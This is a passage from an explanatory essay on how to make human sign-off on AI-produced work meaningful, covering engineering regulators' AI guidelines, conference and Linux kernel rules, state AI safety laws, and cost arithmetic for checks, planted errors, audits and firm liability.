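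The threat of a real penalty doesn't guarantee compliance either. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning, where researchers review one another's papers, restricted how reviewers could use language models. If it found that a reviewer had broken the rules, it rejected the reviewer's own submissions without review. A rejected paper can set back a researcher's career, so the stakes are closer to those in the lawyers' fake-citation cases than to a laboratory bonus. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) still found signs of substantial noncompliance in a survey and in an analysis with AI-detection software. The penalty might have deterred some reviewers, and the rules covered the use of AI, not whether reviewers caught its mistakes.

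Professionals may also disagree about how much of the liability is theirs. Most participants in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a UK interview and focus group study, thought that clinicians should ultimately answer for patient outcomes. But one doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" if the AI's advice was wrong. If she expects the developer to bear half the loss, a check is worth only half as much to her, even if a court would later hold her fully responsible.

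## What would make a sign-off on AI-produced work meaningful?

Engineering regulators answer that doctor's question about blame by holding whoever seals the work responsible for all of it, whatever software produced it. They differ over what that engineer must do before sealing it.

### Rules for engineers and architects

North Carolina's engineering board sets the strictest condition in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). An engineer who uses AI must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". She must also verify the data she feeds in, supervise the work in progress and keep records showing she did so.

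This condition keeps out signers who don't understand the work, but an engineer who could redo a calculation may still not do it. It may also rule out some useful designs. Suppose an AI compares 10,000 layouts for a roof truss and picks the lightest. An engineer can check in an afternoon whether that truss is strong enough, but she could never repeat the search. She may seal the design if "the output" means only the truss and its calculations, but no one may seal it if the output also includes the claim that no other layout would be lighter.

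The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) is looser and treats AI like any other software tool. Engineers should check that the output is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted principles, but they needn't be able to produce it themselves. The board decided that its existing rules already dealt with AI adequately.

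In 2025, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, to which the state licensing boards belong, adopted a position between these two. It requires professionals to perform "independent checks" on AI output and document the methods, data and assumptions behind it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in January 2026, explaining in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) that it was not part of Idaho law. The statement doesn't define "independent", though the word could matter a good deal, since the nurses in the medication study almost never worked out the dose separately.

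Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, gives more practical instructions. Under its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), engineers must test a tool on problems whose answers they already know, look for conditions in which it fails, and record the results. They can't fully verify most language models this way, because nobody outside the developer can inspect how the models work, so the output needs more human review. The guideline also requires engineering firms to decide which tools their staff may use. The regulator will look at all this evidence if someone complains, but usually someone must notice a problem before complaining, so the guideline does little to raise the chance that a missed error is traced back to the signer.

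Architects have not settled the question either. *Building Enclosure*'s "NCARB Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture" (2024) reports that 150 members of architects' licensing boards discussed AI at a workshop and disagreed about how to regulate it. Their national council, NCARB, kept architects accountable for everything under their seals but planned to reconsider whether "responsible control", the architects' equivalent of engineers' "responsible charge", suits work done with AI.

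### Can an engineer seal a design she has only reviewed?

Under the National Society of Professional Engineers' definition of responsible charge, reviewing finished drawings is never enough to justify a seal. Taken literally, this rule would stop an engineer from sealing any design that an AI produced from a single prompt, even if she spent a week checking it.

NSPE's ethics board applied the definition to a hypothetical case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer whose mentor has just retired uses AI to draft a report on a groundwater pollutant and plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer carefully checks the report's key facts against journal articles, but gives the plans a cursory review and adjusts a few things to suit the site, despite never having used the drafting tool before. The client then finds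 that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

The board accepted that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, although it objected that the engineer had shared the client's data and omitted citations. It found that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the plans and had acted unethically by sealing them. The software had drafted both documents before the engineer reviewed them, and the main difference was that the engineer reviewed the report more thoroughly. That is hard to reconcile with a definition under which a later review is never enough.

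The board compares AI with an intern. An engineer should give an intern constraints to work within, challenge the answers and understand them before accepting them. If the same applies to AI, she can probably seal an AI-made design provided she directs the work in stages. She might settle the loads herself, have the AI propose several layouts, choose one, and only then let it size the beams. This is slower than using a single prompt, but she would know which figures were guesses.

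### Signing for code and conference papers

Each contribution to the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, needs a line beginning "Signed-off-by". The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding it. Only a human can make the legal certification, and that person must review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it. But the line itself mainly certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, which can be true even if the code doesn't work.

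According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule came out of a 2025 meeting of senior kernel developers. One of them, Sasha Levin, promised to write down what they had agreed but did not commit to enforcing it.

Another of the kernel's requirements may do more good than the signature. An AI that finds a bug must try to build a "reproducer", a test that makes the bug appear, unless the bug is trivial. The developer who receives the report can run the test before and after the proposed fix, without trusting anyone's account of what they checked. Reports without a reproducer may be ignored.

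STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to discourage people from submitting AI-generated papers they can't explain. For the 2027 conference, each author may appear on at most five submissions, and the *Call for Papers* makes the human authors responsible for the work. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which a visible author explains it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but the *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the new rules as experiments.

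Despite the cap, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. There might have been even more without the cap, but most researchers would struggle to write five good papers for one conference anyway. A looser cap restrains even fewer people. The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, allow 25 papers per author.

The videos are quick to check. At 25 minutes each, watching all of them would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of STOC's programme committee. They are harder to fake than a signature, but AI may help authors prepare their talks, so authors could rehearse explanations they don't understand. They would find it harder to answer questions live.

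### Does any law make an AI executive certify safety?

A 2024 draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to certify every year that they had complied with the bill's safety rules. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed under penalty of perjury, according to the California Legislature's summary. Legislators later removed the perjury penalty, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

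The state laws that followed hold the company responsible for its safety claims but don't require a named executive to certify them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A materially false claim made honestly but carelessly therefore breaks the law, so the standard is close to negligence.

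The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also requires each large developer to give the state three named contacts, but their role is to handle official inquiries. Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the maximum penalty for a false safety statement is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's Senate Bill 53, already in force, has a similar exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Amendments cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

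The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own published safety frameworks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that this auditor would not closely evaluate the quality of the framework itself. Only the very largest developers would need a government-licensed organisation to do that. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

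There is a reasonable case for adding an executive's signature. A chief technology officer knows whether she read a model's test results and told the auditor about any that looked bad. She can certify that much even though she can't check the model the way an engineer checks a beam, because nobody can calculate from its design everything it might do. New York already requires something similar for cybersecurity. At the banks and insurers it regulates, the top executive and the head of information security must sign an annual statement. They can either certify that the company materially complied with the rules or admit that it did not, so they can sign honestly in either case.

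### When errors become rare

Better AI could weaken the incentive to check, even when checking is still worthwhile for everyone else. In the earlier example, 2% of designs contained a serious error, and an engineer under a negligence standard gained $1,000 from an $800 check. Suppose that AI cuts the error rate to 0.2% and nothing else changes. Her gain is now:

0.002 × 0.1 × $500,000 = $100

| Designs with a serious error | Her gain under negligence | Her gain under strict liability | Harm to the public that a check prevents |
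|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | $700 | $70,000 |
| 0.2% | $100 | $70 | $7,000 |

The check costs $800 in both rows. At the lower error rate, she would lose money by checking under either standard, even though the check is worth almost nine times as much to the public as it costs. The public would still benefit from the check as long as at least one design in about 4,400 contained a serious error. To restore her incentive to check under negligence, the authority would have to raise the chance of tracing a missed error to her from 10% to 80%, or her loss from $500,000 to $4 million.

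A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. An office that used to produce 20 designs a week with a serious error rate of 2%, and now produces 200 a week with a rate of 0.2%, still lets about 20 serious errors a year into its drawings.

### Twenty signers or twelve minutes

The engineer may also run out of time. Suppose the $800 pays for four hours of checking. Checking 200 designs a week would then take 800 hours, or 20 people working on nothing else. If the office gives the job to one person, she has 12 minutes for each design.

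Twenty full-time signers would be expensive, but the expense could be justified. With a 70% chance of finding each error, they would catch one about every three and a half weeks, at a cost of roughly $570,000 per error caught, far less than the $5 million of harm in the example. But each signer would find an error only about once every 16 months, which would make the work dispiriting.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how a software company handled a similar increase. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed, which the company met in ten months. Proposed changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

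The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, software reviewed 84% of changes. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from the first human review to approval.

Even so, engineers did not reverse a larger share of the changes. Perhaps the missing reviews would seldom have caught anything serious, or the automated reviewers caught it instead. He and colleagues point out that reversals are a crude measure, which misses many defects and outages as well as code that will be hard to maintain. A software company can also undo most bad changes quickly and cheaply. Its experience is a fair argument for lighter human review where mistakes are that easy to undo, but not for work such as bridge design, where a mistake can't be easily undone once the bridge is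 in use.

### Planting errors for signers to find

If real errors are too rare to keep signers alert, a supervisor can plant some. Suppose she puts a wrong load into 5% of the designs and corrects it before they leave the office. She knows where each planted error is, so she can tell when a signer has missed one.

A fine for each miss could then make checking pay, even if we ignore the signer's liability for real errors. The check reduces her expected fine by 5% × 70% of the fine, which must exceed $800:

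fine > $800 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7) ≈ $23,000

This rule is harsh because even a careful signer misses 30% of errors. If she checked ten designs a week for 50 weeks, she would see about 25 planted errors and miss seven or eight, which would cost her around $170,000, so few people would take the job. The office could instead pay her $23,000 for each planted error she found, but that would come to about $400,000 a year, the same as her time is worth. Planting errors still shows the office whether signers are checking and how well, even though it doesn't make checking cheaper. If they find only a fifth of the planted errors, the office knows that 12 minutes isn't enough.

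Airports have used this method for years. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Laboratory work on rare targets provides part of the reason for doing this. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards. Part of the improvement may come from raising more alarms, which takes time.

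Results at real checkpoints are less encouraging. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had been working with planted images for years. Some testers hid things on their bodies, where practice with X-rayed bags wouldn't help. Planted errors may train people to find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. An office that planted mistyped digits would probably overestimate how well its reviewers check, since participants in the emissions experiment caught those far more often than errors that required knowing the reporting rules.

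### Looking for missing checks

Random back-checks need no deception, and the pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more truthfully with them as part of a larger reform. But they work badly when errors are rare. The chance of finding at least one problem in n randomly chosen items, if a share f of all items has it, is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At an error rate of 0.2%, an office would need to back-check about 1,150 designs to have a 90% chance of finding at least one with an error. At ten a week, this would take more than two years and cost $920,000. A signer who never opened a file could easily go unnoticed for that long.

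Looking for checks that nobody did is much quicker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something similar for leading AI companies, three of which report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, sometimes at random, and question the people responsible for it for up to 90 minutes. Those people would get too little notice to catch up on work they didn't understand, and could not use AI to answer. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

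If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, nine random audits have a 90% chance of exposing at least one, and 17 have a 99% chance. At a failure rate of 5%, a 90% chance requires 45 audits. An engineering office could audit its signers the same way, by asking them to explain how they checked a randomly chosen design.

Nobody has tested comprehension audits yet, and someone can understand a design without having checked it. Daniel Duncan, who managed the Hyatt Regency project, could probably have explained the walkways, but he had not calculated what the second rod would do. An auditor would have to ask to see the calculation. Bodkin and colleagues want failed audits to have no effect on anyone's performance review, so that people answer openly. Their plan puts the pressure on the company's release schedule instead of on a named person.

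### Limits, records and narrower certificates

A limit on volume is the easiest remedy to enforce, since a licensing board can count seals without judging the drawings. If each check takes four hours, the limit would be ten designs a week. Medicare similarly caps how many residents a senior physician may supervise at once. A limit would either require many more signers or leave a lot of AI output that nobody can use. It would also make checking possible without ensuring that it happens. A light workload did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest under the old system.

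Records make it easier to prove that a signer did nothing. The best example is Cigna, whose own data exposed the 1.2-second reviews. But those data were a by-product of the work, and the physicians had no reason to falsify them. If a board asks engineers to write a log of their checks, an AI can produce a plausible one in seconds. A record is more convincing if it would have been hard to make without checking. An example is an independent calculation that reached a slightly different figure, with a note explaining the difference.

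Narrower certificates name the exact act, as the most successful oath in the tax game did. They also save the signer time. Comparing the loads with the site survey might take 20 minutes, whereas checking that a whole set of drawings is correct has no obvious end. But errors can be missed because no certificate covers them, as happened with the Florida bridge, so a good certificate would also list what the signer did not check. Narrow wording doesn't stop people who are willing to sign without checking, as the robo-signed mortgage affidavits showed.

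### Certifying the checking system

The engineer could also certify the process that produces and checks the designs, instead of each design. She would test the process on a random sample and sign for the result.

To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of designs leave the process with a serious error, the signing engineer would need thorough checks of about 1,500 randomly chosen designs to find no errors. At $800 each, these checks would cost $1.2 million. For an office producing 10,000 designs a year, that is $120 per design, compared with $800 if every design were checked. Her signature would also mean something definite, because another engineer could repeat the test.

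The figures assume that the examination finds every error and that the process stays the same. If the office switches to a new AI model in March, the January test may no longer apply. Repeating the test four times a year would raise the cost to $480 per design.

A second AI used to check the first may make the same mistakes. If the first system makes serious errors in 2% of designs and the second catches 90% of them, 0.2% of designs still have serious errors. But if half the errors come from a flaw both systems share, and the second misses all of those while catching 90% of the rest, the figure is 1.1%, more than five times as high. A test by people would reveal this, as long as they didn't rely on the same AI.

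The closest evidence comes from Sarbanes–Oxley. Executives certified that they had evaluated their companies' internal controls, but auditors found most of the faults. An engineer who certifies her own employer's system would also need an outside examiner.

### The moral crumple zone

All these remedies assume that the signer could have prevented the error. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that this is often untrue. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe a human operator who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. Blaming her protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

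In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to spend hours watching for something that almost never happened. Federal investigators found that her phone had distracted her, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber.

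A signer with 12 minutes per design would be in a similar position. Her employer would get the AI's full output and a named person to blame when something went wrong. Ordinary liability law might even help the employer, because she did sign. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), a social psychologist calls this kind of oversight "procedural theater", in which a human reviewer is present but can't act as a real safeguard.

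One way to make a sign-off meaningful is to give the signer real power to refuse. Spatola wants the right to override an AI to work in practice as well as on paper. The Wells Fargo manager who had her staff read the affidavits had no real power to refuse. A signer's refusal should stop the work, and the office shouldn't be able to take the same design to a more willing colleague without telling him why the first signer refused.

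Refusals are also easy to monitor. If an office makes 10,000 designs a year and 0.2% of them contain serious errors, careful signers should find about 14 of the 20 errors. With the work split equally among 20 signers, each would expect to find fewer than one, so a signer who refuses nothing all year may still be checking carefully. But if all 20 refuse nothing, they almost certainly aren't checking or can't refuse.

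The other response is to make the firm liable too, since it decides how many designs each person signs and usually has more money to lose. In the negligence example, at the 0.2% error rate, a firm that stood to lose $4 million would just break even on an $800 check, while an engineer with $500,000 at stake would lose money on it. But the penalty has to be large enough to matter to the firm. New York's maximum for a first false safety statement is $1 million, which is 0.1% of the $1 billion in AI spending that is one of the federal bill's criteria for a "large" developer.

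If sharing liability leaves the signer with nothing at stake, it will weaken her incentive to check, just as insurance does. A better division would make the firm pay for the whole loss but let it recover part from a signer who signed without looking, provided the firm could prove it had given her enough time to check.

### Refusing too much, or refusing the job

A signer can also be too careful, because she may be penalized for approving a bad design but is seldom penalized for delaying a good one. Some of the foreclosure cases that stalled when New York required certificates from lenders' lawyers may have been sound. Someone signing off on AI-drafted replies to patients could likewise refuse unnecessarily, leaving patients to wait longer for advice. An employer could have a second person review samples of both refusals and approvals.

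Some people will refuse to sign, and heavy personal penalties could drive away those whose signatures would be worth having. Under the planted-error rule, a careful engineer would expect to pay about $340 in fines per design on top of $800 for her time, so she would want at least $1,140. A careless engineer might accept much less because he underestimates his risk, as might someone with little to lose. A court can't take $500,000 from a signer who has only $20,000, so his gain from checking at the original 2% error rate is about $40 instead of $1,000.

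Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay victims, but it would also reduce the signer's own loss. An insurer could make up for this by limiting how many designs she signs and testing her with planted errors. It would have its own money at risk and, unlike her employer, would gain nothing if she signed faster.
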